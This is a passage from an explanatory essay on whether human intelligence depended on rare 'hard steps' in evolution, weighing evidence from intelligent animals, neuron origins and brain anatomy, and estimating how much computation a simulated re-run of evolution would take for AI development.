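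Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, worked out how catastrophes change the hard-step model. In one version there are six hard steps, each with an expected time a thousand times longer than the planet stays habitable. A catastrophe returns life to the starting point unless it has completed the first two steps. With around a hundred catastrophes per habitable lifetime, the early steps on successful planets happen in quick succession, because catastrophes reset slower attempts. The later steps spread out over the remaining time, so the record looks as if there had been only four hard steps. If catastrophes threaten complex life more than simple life, hard steps become more frequent towards the present. Estimates of the number of hard steps that assume even spacing may therefore be too low.

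Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be modest if catastrophes happen at plausible rates. Longer gaps between catastrophes are rarer, but they give several hard steps a much better chance of happening.

The effect could be large in Squark's example. If extinctions removed hands completely about once every 100 million years, H would arrive within 100 million years of hands on about 63% of the planets where it arrived at all, instead of 14%. But an extinction doesn't have to remove hands completely. Some animals with hands, or something close to them, survived the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. This is only weak evidence that extinctions usually leave some animals with hands alive, because our ancestors must have survived every extinction for us to be here. Still, if they usually do, the figure moves back towards 14%.

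Mass extinctions are also too infrequent to make a wait of 6 million years typical. A wait that short would be typical only if something undid the preparations for H every few million years. The extinction of a single species might be enough, since most mammal species last a few million years at most. If the abilities that H required kept appearing in small groups of apes that soon died out, a successful group would have had to acquire H quickly. This would explain how an extremely hard step could follow a short wait, but the explanation needs evidence that such groups existed.

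Evolutionary dead ends can make luck even harder to detect. Suppose that nervous systems evolve easily, but almost all of them have a design that can never support human-level intelligence. Whichever design appears first spreads into every niche and keeps out the alternatives. A poor design therefore wins on nearly all planets, and the good design wins only where it appears early, before a poor one can take over. Observers on those rare planets would see that nervous systems evolved quickly, and might conclude that the step was easy.

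If poor designs appear at a rate θ and good ones at a much lower rate λ, and the first to appear wins, a good design wins with probability λ/(λ + θ). The average wait for the winner is 1/(λ + θ), whichever kind it is. The probability can be 1 in 10^1000 even when the average wait is only a few million years. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* treats events that either succeed or fail permanently as *try-once steps*. These steps multiply the chance of success by a constant but don't change the exponent n in Tⁿ, so information about dates cannot reveal them.

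Shulman also allows that evolution may have had some early luck that nobody would notice, such as a neural design that happens to keep working well as brains grow larger. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers could conceivably get stuck with a poor design too, but that people are better than evolution at abandoning one approach and trying another.

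## What do intelligent animals show?

Studying other animals may reveal luck that caused no delay, which the dates of past events can't show. Observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own line of ancestors, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that similar abilities evolved in other lineages. Shulman and Bostrom use *convergent evolution*, the independent evolution of similar traits, to test how hard those traits are to evolve.

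Suppose that nine lineages besides our own had an opportunity to evolve complex learning and tool use. If each had an even chance, at least one would succeed on 99.8% of planets with observers. If each had a 1 in a million chance, at least one would succeed on only about 9 such planets in a million. Finding that at least one had succeeded would therefore favour the even-chance hypothesis by about 110,000 to 1. This holds even in a vast universe. If the chance were 1 in a million, these abilities would still evolve in a second lineage on some planets, but nearly all observers would live on planets where they evolved in only one.

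This calculation assumes that the lineages succeed or fail independently. Real lineages share ancestors, and most of the disagreement about animal intelligence concerns how much this shared ancestry matters.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do. In 1992 the biologists Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one while untrained octopuses watched. When the watchers faced both balls, they usually attacked the colour they had seen the trained animal attack, although they received no reward for it. They may have copied a preference rather than worked anything out, but learning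 by watching is still far beyond what a worm can do. Octopuses therefore count against the idea that the hardest part was getting from the simplest nervous systems to flexible learning.

Tool-making doesn't require a mammal's brain, since some crows make tools. Crows last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. In an experiment that Shulman and Bostrom describe, a crow named Betty had to use a straight wire to get a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Without any training, she bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket out. Biologists later saw wild crows of her species bending twigs to make tools, so she may have adapted an existing habit rather than invented the hook.

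Elephants are closer relatives, with a common ancestor about 100 million years ago. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo a large mirror. They painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible one on the other, to check that the animals weren't reacting to the feel or smell of the paint. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched the white cross with her trunk, but the other two did not. This is modest evidence of intelligence, because only one elephant in three passed and recognising yourself is not the same as reasoning. But elephants also use tools and have some sense of number, and according to a review cited by Shulman and Bostrom, they are comparable to the non-human great apes. If so, evolution can produce roughly ape-level intelligence without anything peculiar to primates.

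Shulman concludes that no hard step towards this level of intelligence can have happened much after the main animal groups appeared, over 500 million years ago.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuits?

The evidence from crows would be weaker if birds and mammals had inherited the circuits for complex thought from their common ancestor, because one piece of luck could then explain both. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute about this. Mammals do much of their reasoning in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds have nothing that looks like it. In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten found similar circuits in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a part of the bird brain without these layers, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later showed that the two structures grow from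 different parts of the embryo's brain, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

In February 2025 *Science* published studies that combined the two approaches. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) tracked when and where neurons form in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The adult circuits looked very similar but had developed at different times, in different orders and in different regions. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) compared brain cells from birds, lizards and mice, and found that birds and mammals build similar circuits from different types of neuron.

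Birds and mammals still probably inherited some of these brain features from a common ancestor. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop, and the neurons that inhibit other neurons are very similar in birds and mammals. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* had earlier proposed that the common ancestor already had the main types of cortical neuron and that its descendants rearranged them. Experts interviewed by Quanta Magazine disagreed about whether the new results favour Karten or Puelles.

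If the circuits did evolve separately, an extremely lucky discovery would have had to happen twice. The neuroscientist Maria Tosches sees the similarity as a sign that there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain. Even if she is right, Hard Intelligence also requires that no gradual path leads to a workable design. Two lineages separately evolving much the same circuits suggests that such a path existed, at least up to the intelligence of a crow. Octopuses became fairly intelligent with a very different layout, so the vertebrate design may not be the only one that works.

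### Did neurons evolve twice?

Octopuses, crows, elephants and humans all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so their intelligence can't show that neurons were easy to evolve. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom treated nervous systems as having evolved only once, and acknowledged that early neurons might involve an extraordinarily hard design problem that we haven't noticed. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, but they could still leave out something subtle.

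A second origin of neurons would make this less likely, and neurons may have evolved separately in comb jellies. Comb jellies, also called ctenophores, are transparent marine predators with nerves and muscles, while sponges have neither. If sponges were the first group to branch off from other animals, neurons could have evolved once, after the split. If comb jellies branched off first, either sponges lost their neurons or neurons evolved twice.

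*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) compared which genes lie together on chromosomes. When two chromosomes fuse and their genes mix, later changes are very unlikely to sort the genes back into the original groups, just as more shuffling is unlikely to separate two packs of cards that have been shuffled together. Sponges share four of these mixed fusions with jellyfish and with the group that includes insects and humans. Comb jellies have the older arrangement, which is also found in single-celled relatives of animals, and this suggests that comb jellies branched off first.

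The result is still disputed. In November 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published an analysis that favoured sponges, but they later alerted the journal to errors that made their results unreliable, according to Science's *Retraction* (2026). Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* reports that Casey Dunn, who found errors in the analysis along with several colleagues, thinks the corrected data strongly support comb jellies. It also says Richard Copley has questioned the statistical significance of the chromosome evidence.

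Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of a young comb jelly's nerve net in three dimensions. The five neurons in that part shared a single continuous membrane instead of connecting through synapses, the junctions where separate neurons normally pass signals. The net did have synapses with other kinds of cell. Burkhardt and colleagues leave open whether the net evolved separately or was inherited and heavily modified. Moroz and Romanova (2023), in *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, argue that neurons evolved more than once and perhaps three times, with separate origins in jellyfish and in the group that includes humans. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* instead considers the neurons of those two groups almost certain to share an origin.

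Even a confirmed second origin of nerve cells would help the evolutionary argument only a little. It would suggest that they are fairly easy to evolve, but comb jellies have no brain, and every animal known for its intelligence descends from the same wormlike ancestor. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* suggests that centralised nervous systems first arose in that ancestor. A nervous system that could evolve into a brain might therefore still have required extraordinary luck.

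### A scaled-up primate brain

No other lineage has independently reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution can't show whether the last step was easy, but the anatomy of the human brain provides some indirect evidence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, and a rodent brain with 86 billion of them would weigh about 35 kilograms.

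In this respect, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. That makes it less likely that human intelligence depended on a new kind of brain tissue, and fits the idea that much of the difference in intelligence between humans and other apes comes from brain size. But we can't tell from a neuron count how the neurons connect or what algorithms they carry out. If Squark's hard component was a lucky change in wiring, it could have appeared without affecting the count.

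Primates may also have been lucky to inherit a brain design that scales so efficiently. This would be the kind of hidden luck Shulman suggested, in which some early neural design happened to work well in larger brains. But in 2016 a team that included Herculano-Houzel found that parrots and songbirds pack neurons even more densely than primates do. Some of these birds have as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much larger brains. Efficient packing has therefore probably evolved at least twice.

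It is harder to tell whether the algorithms also scale. Shulman and Bostrom point out that chess programs beat people at chess, yet engineers can't easily adapt the programs' algorithms to other tasks. Octopuses and crows might similarly have a kind of intelligence that can't develop much further. If so, we could learn little about human intelligence from how easily theirs evolved.

That these animals have gone no further is weak evidence that their brain designs could not scale to human level, since other limits may have held them back. A crow has to be light enough to fly, which limits the size of its brain. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, so they have little time to benefit from what they learn.

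### Lineweaver's case against convergence

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver thinks convergence has misled people who expect to find intelligent aliens. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), he criticises what he calls the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, the idea that other species would evolve human-like intelligence if humans left that niche empty. He uses "human-like intelligence" to mean the ability to build a radio telescope.

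Supporters of the hypothesis often cite the fossil record. Frank Drake, who conducted the first radio search for alien civilisations, told Lineweaver that brains have grown steadily over evolution in all kinds of animals. Lineweaver replies that you can create such a trend by picking any extreme feature of a living species and tracing it back through its ancestors. Elephants' ancestors had shorter noses the further back you look, but nobody concludes that evolution favours long noses. If you leave out the line leading to humans, relative brain size stays about the same in most groups.

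Birds, dolphins, and the group that includes hoofed animals and carnivores are exceptions, because their relative brain size increased after they split from our lineage. Lineweaver argues that these increases weren't truly independent. He compares them to eyes, which evolved separately in many animals but from shared ingredients. The lineages of animals with eyes split about 500 million years ago, after roughly 3.5 billion years of shared history. By then they had the same biochemistry and many of the same genetic "toggle switches", so similar changes were to be expected. Shulman and Bostrom similarly worry that some obscure mechanism in the wormlike ancestor could have been as essential to intelligence as the proteins called opsins, which all animals with eyes use, are to vision.

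This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about aliens, who would share none of those genes. It weakens the evolutionary argument for AI less, because it only places any luck earlier, in the shared ancestor, without showing that there was any. The length of the shared history also doesn't show how much of intelligence had evolved before the lineages split. Humans and chimpanzees shared more than 99.8% of their history, but the differences that matter most here arose after they split.

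Lineweaver also argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, species on separate continents should have evolved it independently, and none did. Australia has been isolated for more than 30 million years and Madagascar for more than 80 million, and neither produced a native species with anything close to human abilities. Monkeys have lived in South America for over 30 million years, and some crack nuts with stones, but none has evolved human-like intelligence. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years but have never built a telescope. Heads evolved only once, and plants and fungi show no tendency to grow them, though he concedes that the first animals with heads might have prevented heads from evolving again in other lineages.

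In a 1995 exchange with the biologist Ernst Mayr, the astronomer Carl Sagan defended the other side, arguing that aliens need only be the "functional equivalent" of humans. He said many routes might lead to such a creature, and their total probability could be substantial even if each is unlikely. Mayr answered that only one of more than 28 major groups of animals had clearly evolved intelligence, with octopuses and their relatives a doubtful second. Sagan objected that microbes had not failed to become intelligent, since humans descend from them. But Lineweaver points out that Mayr meant the lineages that remained microbes, which did not evolve intelligence in about 3 billion years.

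Mayr and Lineweaver make a good case that evolution has no general tendency towards human-like intelligence. But a trait can be rare because it is seldom worth having, rather than because it is hard to evolve. Few animals have trunks, for example, but that doesn't mean trunks need extraordinary luck to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence often has significant drawbacks, such as higher energy use or later maturity, which may outweigh its benefits. An engineer can aim for intelligence directly, even where it wouldn't help an animal leave more offspring. The lack of other species that build telescopes is therefore better evidence that intelligent aliens are rare than that AI is hard to design.

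### Would we expect to have rivals?

Human-level intelligence may be easy to evolve from the level of a crow or an elephant, even though only humans have it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to evolve it may prevent others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions, outlasted all other hominids, and now firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user.

Suppose that ten lineages each have a constant chance of reaching human-level intelligence in any given year, with an average wait of 500 million years. Human-level intelligence would then be far easier to evolve than Hard Intelligence implies. On average, the first lineage would succeed after 50 million years, and the second about 56 million years later. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and the chance that a second lineage would succeed that soon after the first is only about 0.5%. We should therefore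 expect to see no rival even if human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve.

Pre-emption by humans can't explain why Australia had no civilisation 10 million years ago. But if a species there had built one and spread, its members would probably be asking these questions instead of us. The first species to build a civilisation will find no predecessors, however easy that step is. The empty continents can therefore show only how long the first success took, which is again evidence from timing.

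The intelligent animals alive today may share another piece of luck, the asteroid that killed most dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Charts published in the 1970s by the neuroscientist Harry Jerison seem to show that relative brain size changed little while dinosaurs dominated the land and rose in several groups after the impact. If dinosaurs had been keeping brains small, the intelligence of crows, elephants and humans would all depend on that impact.

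More recent fossil evidence complicates this account. Scans of skulls nearly 200 million years old show that the brains of early mammals and their close relatives had already expanded. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and her colleagues reported that mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies in the first 10 million years or so after the impact, because their bodies grew faster. Larger brains evolved later, in several groups. The extinction may have created the opportunity for them to evolve, but it doesn't seem to have favoured intelligence straight away, contrary to Drake's claim that cleverer animals survive such disasters better. Octopus brains don't fossilise well enough to show whether they followed the same pattern.

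Even if the impact was essential, it involved much less luck than Hard Intelligence requires. Major extinctions happen every 100 million years or so, and AI developers would not need to reproduce the extinction of the dinosaurs.

### Where luck could still be hidden

Shulman and Bostrom treat the total probability that intelligence is hard to evolve as the sum of the probabilities of all the particular ways it could be hard. Suppose you start with a 50% probability that no step was extremely hard, and 10% for each of five places where a single such step could have been:

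- before nervous systems;
- in the nervous system of the shared ancestor;
- between that ancestor and the level of a crow or octopus;
- between that level and the level of an ape;
- between apes and humans.

If evidence from other animals rules out an extremely hard step at the third and fourth places, the probability that no step was extremely hard rises to 62.5%. But the probability of an extremely hard step at each of the three remaining places also rises, from 10% to 12.5%. Evidence that most of the path was easy therefore makes an extremely hard last step slightly more likely, because it eliminates some alternatives.

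If evolution got lucky before nervous systems appeared, that would hardly matter to engineers, who can bypass those steps. Luck in the shared ancestor could matter more, since it might have produced a neural design that is very hard to find and unusually easy to build on. But Shulman notes that animal nervous systems are comparatively easy to study and dissect. If worms and snails share the essential design with people, engineers who needed to copy it would not have to start with the human brain.

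Squark places the hard component between apes and humans, so the abilities of other animals are almost no evidence against that idea. The number of intelligent lineages is some evidence against it. Suppose that five lineages have become intelligent enough to attempt the last step, and that fifty would do so before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If the step is extremely hard, the lineage that succeeds is equally likely to be any of the fifty, so there is only a 10% chance that it is among the first five. If the step is easy, the first lineage to succeed is almost certainly among those five. Our early success would then favour an easy last step by nearly 10 to 1.

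This is another version of the timing argument, so the two are not separate evidence. It also has the same weakness. If the last step required hands and a complex social life as well as a crow's intelligence, perhaps only two or three lineages would ever have qualified, and it would not be surprising that the first of them succeeded.

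## How much computation would a repeat of evolution take if Earth was lucky?

The evidence from fossils and other animals does not rule out an extremely lucky step between apes and humans. Such luck would matter a great deal to an engineer who followed the argument from evolutionary algorithms and tried to evolve intelligence on a computer. Several researchers have estimated how much computation this would take, usually assuming that one run of evolution would be enough.

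They measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOPS, with a final S, means FLOP per second. A computer that runs at a billion FLOPS for a minute performs 60 billion FLOP.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count only the work of nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. In artificial evolution, testing each candidate usually takes the most computation, and to test a brain you would probably have to let it develop, learn and act. They therefore count neurons instead of organisms.

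About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Shulman and Bostrom give each one 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, although most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, who together had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

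The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation needs. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments adds another three or four powers of ten, while treating groups of neurons as single units saves two or three compared with the simple model. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life, so the speed it needs is

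10^25 neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10^9.

Multiplying the speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives the total computation. The total doesn't depend on the deadline, since a computer a tenth as fast would do the same work in ten years.

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
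| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34, which is 1,000 times higher. They wrote that even a century of progress at the recent rate would not be enough to close the gap. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers had recently been gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring a supercomputer to about 10^31 FLOPS, which reaches their published lower end but falls 1,000 times short of the corrected one, so the error makes their conclusion look weaker than it is.

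Estimates for the human brain help narrow the range. Joseph Carlsmith's report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimated from the brain's mechanisms that matching its abilities would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. Divided among 86 billion neurons, this is roughly 100 to 1 million FLOPS each, which would put the total for evolution between about 4 × 10^43 and 4 × 10^47 FLOP. But human neurons have unusually many connections, so an insect's neurons may take less computation to simulate.

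### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when it might become affordable to train transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report uses six comparisons with biology, called anchors. The *evolution anchor* is the amount of computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since neurons first appeared.

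Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out its inputs. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10^4 FLOPS. About 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, over a period of roughly 10^16 seconds. The total is

10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

This is close to the lowest figure in the table, but the two estimates agree only if simulating each neuron takes about 1 FLOPS, the lowest value Shulman and Bostrom consider. Cotra estimates that all the world's animals together perform 10^25 FLOPS, while Shulman and Bostrom count 10^25 neurons. At 1,000 FLOPS per neuron, Cotra's figure would be about 3,000 times too low.

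Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in the forecast and treated it as a soft upper limit, reasoning that methods designed by people should be at least as efficient as natural selection.

### A ceiling from physics

Ege Erdil, another forecaster, avoided counting animals by treating the Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy. According to a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information takes at least

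k × T × ln 2

joules of energy, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is a constant of physics, about 1.4 × 10^−23. Ahuja and Schmidt describe the calculation as follows:

1. The Earth receives from the Sun, and radiates back into space, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, this could erase 10^47 bits a year.
3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, which makes each erasure 100 times more expensive and leaves 10^45.
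4. Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
5. Physical systems need 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the Landauer limit.
6. Only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the energy went into evolution.

Taken together, these reductions leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Only the first three items come from physics. They would allow about 10^54 erasures in a billion years, and the rest of the reduction to 10^45 comes from rough judgements about how efficient living things are. The physical limit also would not apply to a computer that never erases information.

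Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's ceiling by assuming that the Earth turns energy into computation no more efficiently than a human does. They got 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the whole body's efficiency and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's alone, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. But a brain that performs 10^15 FLOPS on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 operations from each joule. At that rate, the energy the Earth receives in a billion years would yield about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, far more than either figure. Their figures must therefore include further reductions, presumably for sunlight that living things never capture. The forum version of *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* is labelled a draft that may not be fully fact-checked, so it seems safer not to rely on these tighter ceilings.

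### Simulating the surroundings

Simulating the Earth could take more computation than the upper limit on what took place on Earth, because a simulation has to calculate how atoms move, which they do in nature without any calculation. A blogger writing as Meandering moose allowed just 1 FLOPS per atom for 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, then multiplied by a million to cover other organisms and their environment. Simulating a billion years at that rate would take 10^60 FLOP, a million times the number of bits that the Earth could have erased at the Landauer limit.

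Nobody knows how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra's estimate includes the neurons but not the world that stimulates them. He suggested comparing that world to the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer of about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and to simulations of the atmosphere, which one supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10^13 FLOPS. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running either machine for a billion years would add at most 4 × 10^29 FLOP, negligible beside 10^41.

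One copy of Minecraft would be too small a world for 10^21 animals, however. If the engineers used as much computation for the surroundings as Cotra estimates for the animals' brains, the total would only double. They would then have 10^25 FLOPS for the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres, enough to run one copy of Minecraft for every 25 square metres. That might well suffice for large animals, but is less likely to for soil crowded with worms. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely imitate nature. Engineers could instead use abstract puzzles or games, which take very little computation to run.

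### Comparison with present AI systems

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. Developers often keep such details secret, so newer systems may have used more. Epoch also has to infer some of its figures from test scores. When it tried that method on models whose training computation it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of this size make little difference to a gap of 14 powers of ten, and neither would reaching the next milestone of 10^27 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least that much computation before June 2027.

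Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, developers would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years, but this would require vastly more computing power than exists today. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that about 20 million AI chips were in use worldwide in August 2026. If each chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, together they would take about 160 billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

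The comparison also casts doubt on computation as a measure of what evolution achieved. In Cotra's model, the world's animals perform 10^25 FLOP every second. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the animals in the model would perform in about two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt remark that someone who trusted the model blindly would expect very little from a system trained with so few operations.

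### Adding luck

All these totals assume that one run of evolution would probably produce human-level intelligence. If most runs would fail, the totals are too low. The naive correction is to divide them by the chance of success. Erdil based this chance on Hanson's model of expanding civilisations, in which one such civilisation arises for roughly every 10^20 planets. Simulating evolution on 10^20 planets, at Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP each, would take 10^61 FLOP.

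In a comment on Erdil's post, John Schulman pointed out that running many searches side by side and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer. In the hard-step model, the chance of success within a time T grows as T^N, where N is the number of hard steps. If the chance in one habitable lifetime is p, success becomes likely after about

(1/p)^(1/N)

lifetimes. With p = 10^−20, this is 10^(20/N). Engineers could let a simulation run that long because its sun need never overheat the planet.

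Suppose there are ten hard steps. A hundred simulated planets that run for one lifetime each have a combined chance of success of about 100 × 10^−20, or 10^−18. One planet that runs for a hundred lifetimes takes the same amount of computation, but its chance of success under the formula is near 1. The long run does better because it keeps every step it completes. If a short run completes only six steps before its time is up, those steps are lost and the next planet starts from nothing. If there is only one hard step, there is no partial progress to lose, and many short runs are as good as one long run.

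| Chance of success per planet | Hard steps | Habitable lifetimes needed | Total FLOP, at 10^41 per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−20 | 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 10^−20 | 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 10^−20 | 6 | about 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10^−20 | 10 | 100 | 10^43 |
| 10^−1000 | 7 | 10^143 | 10^184 |

Hanson himself estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Erdil concluded that accounting for luck would multiply the computation needed by at most about a million. He also argued that it might not increase the computation at all, because the abilities that matter most evolved within the last 10 million years, too quickly to have involved a hard step. This argument works only if the step could not have happened much earlier.

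The chance of success grows as T^N only while T is much shorter than the expected waiting time of every step, so extending this rule to near-certainty is an approximation. It works fairly well if the steps are equally hard. With ten such steps and a 10^−20 chance of success in one lifetime, each step would take 22 lifetimes on average. The rule would then put near-certainty at 100 lifetimes, but a run of that length would succeed only about 2% of the time. A run of about 210 lifetimes would have an even chance.

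The formula can fail badly if some steps are much harder than others. Suppose there are two hard steps, and one takes ten lifetimes on average. For the overall chance to be 10^−20, the other must take 5 × 10^18 lifetimes on average. After a few dozen lifetimes, the easier step has almost certainly happened, and more time helps only with the harder one. The engineers would need several hundred million times the 10^10 lifetimes in the table.

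The figures in the table are therefore close to the best case for each number of steps. In Squark's account, most of the luck lies in a single step, so the correction would be close to the naive one, and Hard Intelligence would multiply the computation needed by nearly 10^1000 instead of 10^143. If the luck lay in avoiding a dead end, extra time would not help. A poor neural design that spreads across a simulated planet could still be there a trillion years later, and the engineers would have to remove it or start again.

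Erdil's correction is limited only because Hanson's model gives a definite chance of success. Under SSA, with evolved beings as the reference class, our existence in an infinite universe is compatible with a chance per planet as low as 10^−1,000,000. More hard steps would make the correction smaller, but the timing evidence makes more than about a dozen unlikely. Even with twelve equally hard steps, a chance of 10^−1,000,000 would multiply the computation needed by more than 10^83,000. Someone who accepts SIA can dismiss such extreme values, but under SSA the correction has no upper limit.

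### What engineers could save

Engineers would not have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acts on traits that have little to do with thinking, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. In a dangerous environment, animals often die before the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and doesn't make use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Engineers could select directly for intelligence, using gradually harder tests.

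Shulman and Bostrom think these improvements could save 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, and say they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. Whether the project is feasible depends on which figure is right. Cotra's total would have to fall by just over 14 powers of ten to match the largest known training run, and the total based on the very simple neuron model in the first table would have to fall by nearly 18.

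Engineers can also skip the evolution of bodies and metabolism. This avoids an enormous amount of natural selection, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects. But estimates based on neurons already exclude those organisms, so subtracting them again would double-count the reduction.

Modern AI developers also use a better search method than evolution. They train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a slight change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts all the numbers to reduce the errors. For a network with a trillion adjustable numbers, testing each one separately would take a trillion trials, but gradient descent gets the same information with about as much computation as three trials. Evolution is faster than testing one change at a time, because a population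 tries out many mutations at once and sex combines them, but its only feedback is which animals leave descendants.

Evolution also wastes most of what animals learn. Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the members of one generation perform many billions of learning steps during their lives, and that the results are lost when they die. Their offspring inherit their genes but have to learn almost everything again. A neural network, by contrast, carries what it has learned from each training step into the next.

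These savings would not be enough if evolution needed as much luck as Hard Intelligence implies. A reduction of 25 powers of ten would still leave 10^159 of the original 10^184 FLOP. But better methods might also reduce the need for luck. Some steps may have been rare only because their intermediate stages were of no use to an animal, and engineers could reward those stages directly. This would not help under Hard Intelligence, which implies that there are no intermediate stages to reward.

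### Upper and lower limits

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, values Cotra's method for the limits it sets rather than for a precise date. The evolution anchor can serve as an upper limit because, if a simulation using 10^41 FLOP would probably produce human-level intelligence, nobody needs more computation than that. If evolution was lucky, this reasoning fails because the simulation would probably produce nothing intelligent. Erdil's ceiling has the same weakness, since it limits the amount of computation evolution did on Earth, not the amount a successful search would require.

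These estimates also don't set a lower limit on the computation needed to build intelligence. Nobody has shown that every method must take as much as evolution did, and a person who understood how intelligence works might write down a design after very little computation. That could be true even if evolution reached a design only by extraordinary luck and repeating its search would take 10^184 FLOP.

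Once a good design exists, using it takes comparatively little computation. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOPS, a person performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30, roughly a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. This figure excludes the computation evolution needed to design the brain. The figures for language models also exclude part of that computation, because developers train the models on text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

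## Does AI have to be copied from humans?

Engineers would not need to repeat evolution's search, however lucky it was, if they could use its result. Squark's *Computation complexity of AGI design* concludes that they will have to use it. In the strong form of this claim, engineers must emulate or reverse-engineer the brain, because nothing else will serve as a template. In the weak form, they can design the machine themselves, but it has to learn from what people produce, such as text. Squark, writing before large language models existed, defended only the strong form.

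### Extracting the hard part

Squark proposed either reverse-engineering a whole brain and improving its easy component, E, or extracting the hard component, H, and writing a new E around it.

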